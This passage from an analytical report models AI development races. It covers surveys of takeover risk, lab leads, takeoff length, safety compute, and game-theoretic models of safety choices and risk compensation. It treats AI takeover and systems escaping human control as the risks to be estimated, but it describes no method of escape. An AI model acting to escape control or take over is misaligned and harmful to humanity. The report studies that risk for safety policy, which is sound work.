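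The median answer of 5 percent describes a typical researcher, but a race model that starts from it in effect leaves out the minority who gave very high answers. Those answers make the mean three times as high as the median, and an analyst who wants to give every researcher's view equal weight should use the mean.

Who is asked matters at least as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, and that small changes in wording can substantially change the answers. The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 percent before it began. They had chosen to attend, and they answered a slightly different question two years after the researchers did.

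### Conditional and unconditional figures

The 75 percent estimate is conditional on AI already being able to automate coding and on nothing slowing the laboratories down. Samotsvety's 25 percent covers every future up to 2100, including those in which powerful AI never arrives or governments regulate it strictly. The two figures measure different probabilities, so they can't be treated as high and low estimates of the same risk.

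*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) divides the argument for AI risk into two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The probability of disaster is the probability of the first premise times the probability of the second given the first. Samotsvety put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81 percent. If a takeover requires transformative AI, and the overall chance of a takeover is 25 percent, then the chance of a takeover given such AI is about 0.25/0.81, or 31 percent.

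The 31 percent figure averages over fast and slow developments, so it is still not the danger at full speed. Suppose half of the futures with transformative AI involve a full-speed race, and the other half carry a 15 percent risk. The full-speed half must then carry a 47 percent risk for the average to be 31 percent. The weights are invented, but they show that someone can hold Samotsvety's view and still think a full-speed race very dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the 25 percent and the survey medians as lower values for the full-speed probability. They are reasonable to try in a model, but neither source gave them as estimates of that probability.

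Conditions can't explain the whole disagreement, though. A researcher who accepts the 75 percent but gives 5 percent overall must think a full-speed takeoff has at most a 1 in 15 chance of happening. Some researchers may well think so, but many of the others must believe that advanced AI is much easier to control than the AI Futures Project thinks.

Samotsvety also estimated a 38 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) being developed by 2070. This can't be compared directly with the 31 percent either, because it includes catastrophes other than takeovers and assumes the technology arrives by an earlier date.

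The spread around an estimate matters too. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, points out that most models of AI catastrophe require several steps to go wrong, so worlds with very low risk are more common than the average suggests. If three steps are needed, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 20 or 80 percent, the average risk is 12.5 percent. But the risk is 3.2 percent or less in half of the cases, and 51 percent in one case out of eight. Racing may be close to harmless in the low-risk cases and terrible in the high-risk ones, so an analyst should again estimate its effect in each case before averaging.

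### The lead

The AI Futures Project judges that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn from American ones, partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese companies needed a year to make four to eight months' worth of progress on their own, they would be moving at one third to two thirds of their present speed.

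The United States' one-year lead is available only if all the leading American companies stop together. If one company stops alone, its closest competitor may be another American company a few weeks behind, and everyone else can keep learning from the companies that continue. An analyst who gives each of three competing companies a one-year lead has therefore confused the country's lead with a company's.

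Analysts can measure the gap between two laboratories by comparing the dates on which their models reach the same score. If one laboratory's model scores 150 on a capability index in January and its rival's scores 150 in June, the gap is five months. The index should combine many skills, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, since a rival may be ahead in mathematics and behind in coding. Analysts can apply the same method to closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. But the method dates each model by its release, and a laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so the leader can be much further ahead than the public scores suggest.

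The United States may also lose its lead suddenly, because American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company builds it, and the lead in months shown on the index would then matter little. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead at the level where it matters most.

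A developer also has to measure how much of its lead it uses up. Gan measures this by the longest delay at any capability level, because a rival can overtake at any of them. A laboratory that reaches an early milestone ten months late and the last one only four months late has used ten months of its lead, even though it later made up six of them.

### The length of the takeoff period

The 18 months in the AI Futures Project's example is also a judgement, separate from the date when the takeoff starts. The group's members have median start dates between 2027 and 2030, and each member is substantially uncertain. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. *AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes, but the gap between these two dates doesn't give the length of the takeoff period either, because superintelligence is a later milestone than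 AI that surpasses top experts.

Subtracting the median start date of a takeoff from its median end date can give a misleading estimate of its length, even when the milestones are right. For example, an expert might consider three scenarios equally likely. In the first, the takeoff starts in 2027 and lasts five years. In the other two, it starts in 2029 or 2031 and lasts one year. The median start is 2029 and the median end is 2032, three years apart, but the median length is one year. Analysts should therefore ask experts for the length directly.

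The length of the takeoff affects how much a lead matters. Six months is a third of an 18-month takeoff and a sixth of a 36-month one. How progress is spread over the takeoff matters too. In Gan's model, AI speeds up AI research, so the leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and only three for the second. A rival following the same path six months behind trails by 10 percent of the scale six months after the leader starts and by 71 percent when the leader reaches the end, so a lead that seems unimportant at first may become decisive.

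The danger probably isn't spread evenly over the takeoff either. The AI Futures Project expects less of it early than late. Gan quantifies this by assuming that three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale, and also assumes that half of the hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard. No data support either split. An analyst can ask experts to estimate both, for example by asking how likely a catastrophe would be during a year in which capability stayed at a given level.

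### The present safety effort

The share of effort that a laboratory now devotes to safety can be measured by staff, compute, papers or money, and these measures can give very different answers. A staff count depends on whether the company includes people who handle abuse reports or write policy. Compute leaves out research that needs few chips. A count of papers leaves out work a company keeps secret, and it gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. Money covers both people and chips, but one expensive experiment can cost more than a small team's work for a year.

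Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research, 50 percent for capability research and 45 percent for customers. The 5 percent is not a measurement. The AI Futures Project also mentions 5 percent, but as a possible initial legal minimum, which it would later raise to about 25 percent. It chose a low starting point so that little would be lost if companies used all of that compute for capability research anyway.

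Companies might use their safety compute to improve their models in other ways, because much research serves both purposes. For example, a better way of making a model follow instructions can make it safer and more useful. A company also knows far more about its own projects than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project would avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute, so a company that used it to improve its models would also help its rivals. Companies could already publish how they divide their compute, but the group thinks they are unlikely to do so on their own because it isn't in their competitive interest.

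The share of compute that a laboratory now uses for safety determines how much an increase would achieve. In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because a laboratory learns by watching its own systems. The other half grows with the square root of the compute used for safety. The table shows how much faster a laboratory would learn if it raised its share to 25 percent.

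| Present share of compute used for safety | Speed of learning at 25%, relative to now |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 times |
| 5% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 1.3 times |

So a legal minimum of 25 percent would triple the speed of learning in a laboratory that now does very little, but raise it by only about a third in one that already uses 10 percent. The square root is also an assumption. Even an accurate count of today's effort would not measure what that effort produces. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, a laboratory could be making faster progress with the same staff.

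### Eliciting safety productivity

Safety productivity is how much a month of safety research lowers later hazard. Gan notes that nobody has measured it, but an analyst can infer it from an expert's answers to three questions.

1. A laboratory has just automated coding and continues at full speed. What is the probability of an AI takeover before AI surpasses top experts in almost every field?

2. The laboratory instead stops capability research for twelve months, does its usual amount of safety research, and then continues at full speed. No rival overtakes it. What is the probability now, counting the twelve months?

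3. What is the probability of a takeover during the twelve months alone?

The analyst converts the answers into cumulative hazards H₀, H₁ and E, using H = −ln(1 − P). If each month of safety research multiplies all later hazard by e^(−σ), twelve months multiply it by e^(−12σ). The hazard with the extra year is therefore

H₁ = E + H₀e^(−12σ),

and solving for σ gives

σ = ln(H₀ / (H₁ − E)) / 12.

A month of research then removes a fraction 1 − e^(−σ) of later hazard. Gan takes the first two answers, 75 and 40 percent, from the AI Futures Project, so H₀ is 1.386 and H₁ is 0.511. In his model, the pause itself adds a hazard of about 0.018. These values give a σ of 0.086, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard.

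The result depends heavily on the second answer. The table keeps the first answer at 75 percent and E at 0.018.

| Judged risk with an extra year | Later hazard removed by a month of research | Time to halve later hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.6% | 19 months |
| 50% | 5.8% | 12 months |
| 40% | 8.3% | 8 months |
| 30% | 11.1% | 6 months |

Few experts could say with confidence whether the risk would be 40 or 50 percent, yet the choice makes a difference of almost four months in the time needed to halve the hazard. An analyst should therefore ask experts for a range and carry all of it through the calculation.

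Two experts can agree about safety research while disagreeing about the danger. One might think an extra year would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and the other that it would lower the risk from 25 to 10 percent. The first may sound much more hopeful about the research, but both estimates imply the same rate, about 8.3 percent a month, provided the danger of the pause itself is smaller in the same proportion for the second expert.

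The 40 percent, however, was the AI Futures Project's guess for a safety-case regime, not an answer to the second question. Gan treats the regime as if it were a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff. Besides giving researchers more time, such a regime would encourage companies to choose safer designs and to withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. If half of the reduction in log hazard came from measures like these, a month of research would remove only about 4 percent. The error could also go the other way, since achieving the same reduction with less than a year of delay would imply that each month removed more.

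Asking about a longer pause can show whether productivity stays constant. At a constant 8.3 percent a month, a second year would lower the risk from 40 to about 18 percent, and a ten-year pause would leave less than 3 percent, nearly all of it from the pause itself. Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, which provides about a decade, is much higher, at 15 percent. Part of the gap may come from other kinds of catastrophe and from the more capable systems that Plan A allows in the meantime, but the gap is still a good reason not to apply the one-year figure to a full decade.

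The timing of the laboratory's extra year also matters. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research, but that a vast number of trustworthy, human-level AI researchers might solve the problem in a few years. If he is right, a month of research near the end of the takeoff could be worth far more than a month at the beginning, as long as the AI systems doing it are not misaligned. Analysts should therefore ask the second and third questions again for a pause at a higher level of capability, when AI would be both more helpful and more dangerous.

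## How much safety competitors choose when they decide once

After estimating the danger, the lead and the cost of safety, an analyst predicts how much safety competitors will choose. In the simplest models, each competitor decides once and cannot react to the others, as when developers A and B chose whether to test. In this section's models, every competitor chooses how much safety work to do.

### A race that the highest score wins

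Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its system first. That system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

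The only disadvantage of safety in this model is that it lowers a team's score. A team without rivals would therefore pick s = 1, as would all teams under a common rule. The catastrophe probability in the coordinated benchmark is zero, so all the risk in the model is race-added.

Suppose that everyone's capability is public and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader picks safety s, the second team can overtake only by picking less than s − Δ. Overtaking would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ, and letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind if

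s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader picks the highest level of safety that meets this condition:

s = min(1, Δ/e).

The leader chooses the most safety it can without giving the second team an incentive to undercut it on safety, since choosing less would add danger without improving the leader's chance of winning.

For example, if e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader picks s = 0.4 and accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win with safety just under 0.2, but letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team would overtake, because winning with safety just under 0.4 is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing.

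An analyst who doesn't know the capabilities has to average over them. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so the expected risk is

P = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

That is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. With lower enmity, the leader is completely safe whenever the gap is at least e, and averaging min(1, Δ/e) over all gaps gives

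P = 1 − [1 − (1 − e)^(n+1)] / [e(n + 1)].

For two teams with e = 0.5, this is 1 − 0.875/1.5, or 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same three figures.

These percentages are not forecasts. They are so high largely because, in the model, a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If such a team instead had a 20 percent chance of causing one, and safety reduced that chance linearly to zero, the leader would still pick s = Δ with two teams and e = 1. The expected risk would then be 20 percent of two thirds, or about 13 percent.

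With e = 0.5, the risk is also 13 percent, higher than the roughly 8 percent you would get by taking a fifth of 42 percent. When recklessness meant certain disaster, a second team with moderate enmity sometimes preferred to let the leader win. Now it has at least an 80 percent chance of success if it overtakes, so it always wants to overtake. Because a milder danger makes the teams less careful, an analyst can't simply scale the published figures down.

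### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. Let capabilities run from 0 to µ. If no team knows any capability, even its own, they all pick the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra victory is worth es, the difference between winning and letting an equally safe rival win. But the cut also makes the victories it would have had anyway more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

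s = µ/(en),

or the team picks s = 1 if this is above 1. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the same reasoning gives

s = c/[e(n − 1) + 1],

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams then take the largest risks. The table applies the formulas to several cases.

| Teams | Enmity e | Capability range µ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
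|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

When µ is 1, giving up all safety improves a team's score by as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When µ is 4, it improves the score by only a quarter of that, so teams gain less from reducing safety and the risk is lower. Making safety work lower a team's score by less amounts to raising µ, though in other models this doesn't always lower the risk.

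In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the case. If each team knows only its own, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When µ is large, the probability that all the teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. If capabilities are public, the winner can be dangerous as long as the second team is close behind, so the risk shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ.

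More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

Today's leading AI laboratories know their own models well and can test the ones their rivals release, but they can't see the models that rivals use only internally. An analyst should therefore calculate the risk both for the case where all teams' capabilities are public and for the case where each team knows only its own. The case where teams know nothing about capabilities fits these laboratories poorly, although Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that developers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work.

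### How much a small advantage matters

Even the smallest advantage in score decides the race of Armstrong and colleagues, which amounts to assuming unlimited contest sensitivity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, the first state's odds of winning are

exp[m(k₁ − k₂)],

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, exp is the exponential function and m is the contest sensitivity, which they call decisiveness. Gan's rule has the same form but uses months of lead instead of scores.

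If the two states are equally capable, each chooses s = 2/(em) in the model, up to a maximum of 1. If they aren't, the model has to be solved numerically. The table gives results for public capabilities that are uniform between 0 and 1, with e = 1.

| Contest sensitivity m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety if capabilities are equal | Expected risk over all gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
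| 3 | 57% | 0.67 | 28% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.33 | 57% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.10 | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 | 67% |

Raising the sensitivity from 3 to 6 doubles the risk but changes a slightly higher-scoring competitor's chance of winning by only 8 percentage points. Few experts could tell these two contests apart, so an estimate should include both. At very high sensitivity the risk falls a little, because a clear leader no longer needs a margin against bad luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same mild decline in their simulations.

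They also find that learning a rival's capability can lead a team to raise or lower its safety. In one example, two teams have e = 1, capabilities between 0 and 1, and unlimited contest sensitivity. A team with a capability of 0.9 that knows nothing about its rival picks a safety of 0.45, which leaves a 55 percent risk. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.2, it raises its safety to 0.7, and the risk falls to 30 percent. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.8, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent. Over all possible pairs of teams, the two effects cancel exactly in this case, so the expected risk is 67 percent with or without the information.

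Lower contest sensitivity weakens the harmful effect most. Two rivals who know they are close have less reason to cut safety when a small advantage no longer decides the race. A weak team that can't see its rival still doesn't know how far behind it is, so it keeps taking large risks. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when m is above 6. At these values of µ and e, the formulas for unlimited sensitivity give almost exactly the same risk in both cases, about 49 percent, so the example is a poor guide to how large the difference could be in other races.

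Requiring laboratories to disclose their capabilities therefore helps when the gap between them is large or when luck matters a great deal. It can do harm when two laboratories are almost level and expect whoever finishes first to win everything.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four. Public knowledge of the true gap might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations. The examples make the mechanism plausible, but they are better evidence about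 speed than about how much danger each side accepted.

The same paper drops the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, each team gets only half the benefit of its own precautions if it wins, so it takes fewer. For two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with unlimited contest sensitivity and e and µ both 1, the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent. If a losing laboratory's system could also escape human control, the risk estimates of Armstrong and colleagues are therefore too low in this respect.

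### When the least careful competitor sets the danger

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that every competitor finishes a system and chooses how powerful to make it. A catastrophe follows if any system exceeds an unknown threshold, so the least restrained competitor determines whether one happens. A competitor's payoff is π for winning, 0 for losing without a catastrophe, and −1 if there is a catastrophe.

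The odds between two competitors are the ratio of their systems' power raised to α, the contest sensitivity in this model. If α is 3, a system that is 10 percent more powerful has odds of 1.33 to 1. If α is 30, it has odds of 17 to 1. When danger rises in a straight line with power, the catastrophe probability in the safest equilibrium among N competitors is

P = 1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

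unless the technology's maximum danger is lower than this. The table uses π = 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

| Competitors | Catastrophe probability, α = 3 | Catastrophe probability, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

With π = 0.1, a competitor would accept at most a 9 percent risk of catastrophe to be certain of winning. But two such competitors end up with a 42 percent risk when α is 30, and each has only an even chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. Neither can reduce the danger by being more careful alone, because the other's system would still be just as dangerous.

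These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because if everyone else has dropped all restraint, a competitor that holds back only lowers its chance of winning. Polborn argues that competitors would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium. That is plausible if they trust one another's judgement, but an estimate should also include the risk if they don't.

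The competitor with the highest π determines the level of safety in the safest equilibrium, and the others match it. If one of two competitors has a π of 0.1 and the other 0.02, the risk with α = 3 is still 6.7 percent. An analyst who gave both the average value of 0.06 would get 4.2 percent. Models that give every competitor the same attitude to risk, such as Armstrong and colleagues' model, can therefore underestimate the danger from one unusually reckless laboratory.

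More competitors make this race safer, because a small increase in power is less likely to beat all of them. But this result depends on the single unknown threshold, which makes ten equally powerful systems no more dangerous than one. If each system could fail independently, every extra competitor would add risk, and the total risk could rise even as each competitor became more careful.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

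Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an NBER working paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of the pool to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

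A much simpler, invented model shows how this can happen. Each firm spends a share x of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is x divided by the sum of all the firms' shares, and if it wins, its system causes a catastrophe with probability x. Winning safely is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. With n firms, the equilibrium is

x = 1 / [1 + 2n/(n − 1)].

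| Firms | Resources spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

A firm in a crowded race rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from the extra danger in its own system. In Polborn's earlier model, a reckless competitor endangers itself even when it loses. So whether more laboratories make a race more dangerous depends partly on whether a laboratory's system is dangerous even if the laboratory loses.

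The invented model also has a critical number of firms, like the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, and here it is three. In a race of five, each firm's expected payoff is −14, but a firm that left while the other four raced would expect −27 from the risk of catastrophe alone. The critical number depends on how bad the catastrophe is. It would be four if each firm's loss from a catastrophe were only half the value of winning.

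In the working paper, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous if the number of firms is above the critical number, but safer if the number is below it. An article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains that below the critical number, firms can use the extra resources to spend more on safety as well as on speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms.

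That result is about the danger once AGI arrives, but a government may care more about the danger over a given period. For example, suppose extra resources lower the chance of catastrophe on arrival from 20 to 18 percent but raise the chance that AGI arrives within ten years from 50 to 60 percent. The risk over the decade rises from 10 to 10.8 percent. In a race model that leaves out the date of arrival, the extra resources would appear to improve safety.

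The most direct remedy in the working paper is merging firms. Dziuda suggests also supporting the remaining firms so that they can afford both safety and progress. In the invented model, merging five firms into two lowers the risk from 29 to 20 percent. But customers may pay more when fewer firms compete.

A firm can also benefit from committing to go slower. Suppose one of the two firms in the invented model commits to spending only 10 percent of its resources on speed. Its rival then does best by cutting its own share from 20 to about 15 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 20 to 13 percent. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22, even though its chance of arriving first falls from 50 to 39 percent. Its rival's expected payoff rises from 20 to 38.

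The commitment has to be credible, though, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm could raise its payoff to 27 by secretly spending 18 percent on speed. A public promise without inspection is therefore worth little in a model like this. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that the same pressure explains why some AI companies ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm lets each be safer without falling behind.

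In the working paper, a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed can also lower the risk, by offering a safer route to AGI and making private firms more cautious. The project would have to stay cautious, because a government that joined the race mainly to win would be another competitor, and the paper's result about fragmentation suggests that adding one would raise the risk.

### When one decision is enough

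A one-decision model is reasonable when competitors must set their safety level early and can't easily change it. For example, a laboratory may divide its computing power before a long training run and learn what its rivals did only when they release their models. A one-decision model also suits the end of a race, when nobody has time to respond. It needs few inputs, so an analyst can quickly see whether the number of competitors or the contest sensitivity matters more.

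A model in which competitors decide once is much less useful when they choose repeatedly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental race in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front at the end wins a prize. Each unsafe choice increases the chance that a company loses everything it has earned.

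*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what would happen if two companies in such a race had to choose at the start to be always safe or always unsafe. The result depends on the chance that an always-unsafe company loses everything. Below 51.5 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1 percent, the only one is for both to be safe, and in between, either equilibrium is possible. A company that can choose again each round might instead start safely and cut corners only when its rival pulls ahead, as the paper's title describes, but a model with a single decision cannot predict when that would happen.

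The danger in this game also falls only on the company that took the risk, and a shared catastrophe can deter less. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players choose when to deploy AGI, and the loss from a catastrophe enters all their payoffs in the same way. The loss therefore cancels out when a player decides whether to go first, so even an enormous one doesn't slow the race. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts more restraint because the winner's own precautions determine the danger. It would predict too much caution if the danger came mostly from the technology itself, regardless of who built it.

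Treating safety as free apart from its effect on the race also distorts race-added risk. A real laboratory without rivals would still save some money and time by skipping precautions, so the benchmark risk would be above zero. Using a benchmark of zero attributes to competition some danger that would exist without it. An analyst can correct this by including the safety tax in the payoffs and solving for the benchmark as well as the race.

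Finally, a model without dates can't include a lead measured in months. It can show that a laboratory would choose less safety, but not whether that means skipping two weeks of tests or a year of research. It also leaves out the hazard that builds up while developers wait, and can't represent a leader that pauses until a rival catches up, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An analyst could convert each level of safety into months of work, but the result would then depend on when the laboratory did that work.

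## Whether cheaper safety lowers the risk

Safety measures can become much cheaper, as Anthropic's classifiers did in about a year. Suppose researchers publish a method that halves the danger of any given AI system, and every developer can use it. An analyst would be right to halve the hazard in a race estimate only if developers went on building the same systems at the same speed. They might instead build more powerful systems, because these would now be no more dangerous than the ones they had planned. This is risk compensation, which means using part of a safety improvement to gain speed or capability.

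### Evidence from roads and racetracks

The idea is best known from studies of driving. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that American drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risks. Robertson disputed this in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), citing studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths. Later evidence on seat belts mostly supports Robertson. Cohen and Einav found in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) that belts reduce traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant sign of riskier driving. A replication listed by FORRT under the same title links the stricter kind of belt law to 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

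Antilock brakes are a harder case. They stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, and they work very well on test tracks. In the early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without them, and the two groups crashed about equally often. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* identifies six ways the drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer. Using American data from 1995 to 2007, Kahane and Dang (2009) found in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* that the brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6 percent for cars but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes, partly because fatal crashes in which cars ran off the road rose by 9 percent.

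But a disappointing result doesn't prove that drivers compensated. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speed of passing cars in Ohio and used their licence plates to find out which had antilock brakes. The cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster on average at each site, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that drivers were not compensating. Kahane and Dang could not explain the extra run-off-road crashes, but suggested that some drivers may still not know how to use the brakes.

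The evidence is stronger for drivers who compete. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where the same drivers keep racing on the same tracks while their cars become safer. According to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), they concluded that safer cars reduce injuries but increase accidents. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk.

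*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that applies the idea to AI, suggests that racing drivers compensate more than ordinary drivers because going slightly faster may win them the race, while ordinary drivers gain little from extra speed. AI developers in a race have a similar incentive, but the size of the effect in NASCAR is weak evidence of its size in AI.

### The safety-performance trade-off model

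Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe analysed risk compensation among AI developers in a 2022 working paper. Their safety-performance trade-off model is also available as an interactive tool, GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, introduces it with a puzzling scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but a few years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

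In the model, a company's effort produces both performance and safety. Each level of safety limits the performance the company can reach, and accepting more risk raises that limit. Each company chooses a point on this tradeoff curve. Higher performance makes the company more likely to win and makes the system more valuable, but only if there is no disaster.

A safety breakthrough raises the whole curve. A company can then have a safer system with the same performance or a more capable system with the same risk. Companies choose again, knowing that their rivals have the same opportunity. The risk depends on where they end up on the new curve, so the breakthrough alone can't determine it.

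A small invented model can produce all the possible outcomes. Two companies each choose a performance p, and each company's system adds a hazard of (p/A)², where A measures how much everyone knows about safety. A catastrophe leaves both companies with nothing, and danger is the only drawback of higher performance. In one version, a company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so only the ratio of the two performances matters. In the other, the first company's odds of winning are exp[2(p₁ − p₂)], so only the difference between the performances matters. The equilibrium is p = A/2 in the first version and p = A²/2 in the second.

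| Safety knowledge A | Risk if performance stays at 0.5 | Ratio decides | Ratio decides, performance at most 0.75 | Difference decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 39% | 39% | 68% |
| 2 | 12% | 39% | 25% | 86% |
| 4 | 3% | 39% | 7% | almost 100% |

If the ratio of the companies' performance decides who wins, they use all of the safety improvement to increase performance, and the risk stays the same. An extra unit of performance matters less when both companies already have a lot of it, which keeps them from adding enough to raise the risk. If the difference in performance decides who wins, an extra unit is worth the same at any level, so when each unit becomes less dangerous, the companies add so many that the total risk rises.

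The fourth column includes what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Better safety knowledge doesn't reduce the risk until the companies reach this boundary. After that, they can't offset safety improvements by increasing performance, so the risk falls. A boundary would also limit the increase in risk in the last column. With maximum performance set at 0.75, the risk would rise to 53 percent, then fall as safety knowledge improved further.

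Safety research is therefore most useful when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. If companies are moderately careful and stay well below it, a small improvement may just encourage them to go further, and only a large one is guaranteed to help.

Modeling Cooperation warns that the model leaves out one way the boundary itself could move. Safety research may help developers find technologies that allow higher performance, and then even companies at the boundary would compensate somewhat. This is a serious limitation for AI, since much safety research also makes models more capable.

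The group thinks a rise in risk is highly unlikely in practice. It would require both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins, as in the last column of the table. The first condition is more restrictive, since a method that works on today's systems may fail on much stronger ones, and a developer would then have good reason not to build them. As for the second, rules based on differences are common in race models, including Gan's.

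### Compensation without rivals

Rivals aren't necessary for risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single laboratory that chooses a capability C after others have done an amount S of safety work. With b for the value the laboratory places on a world without its system, its expected payoff is

(C + b)e^(−C/S).

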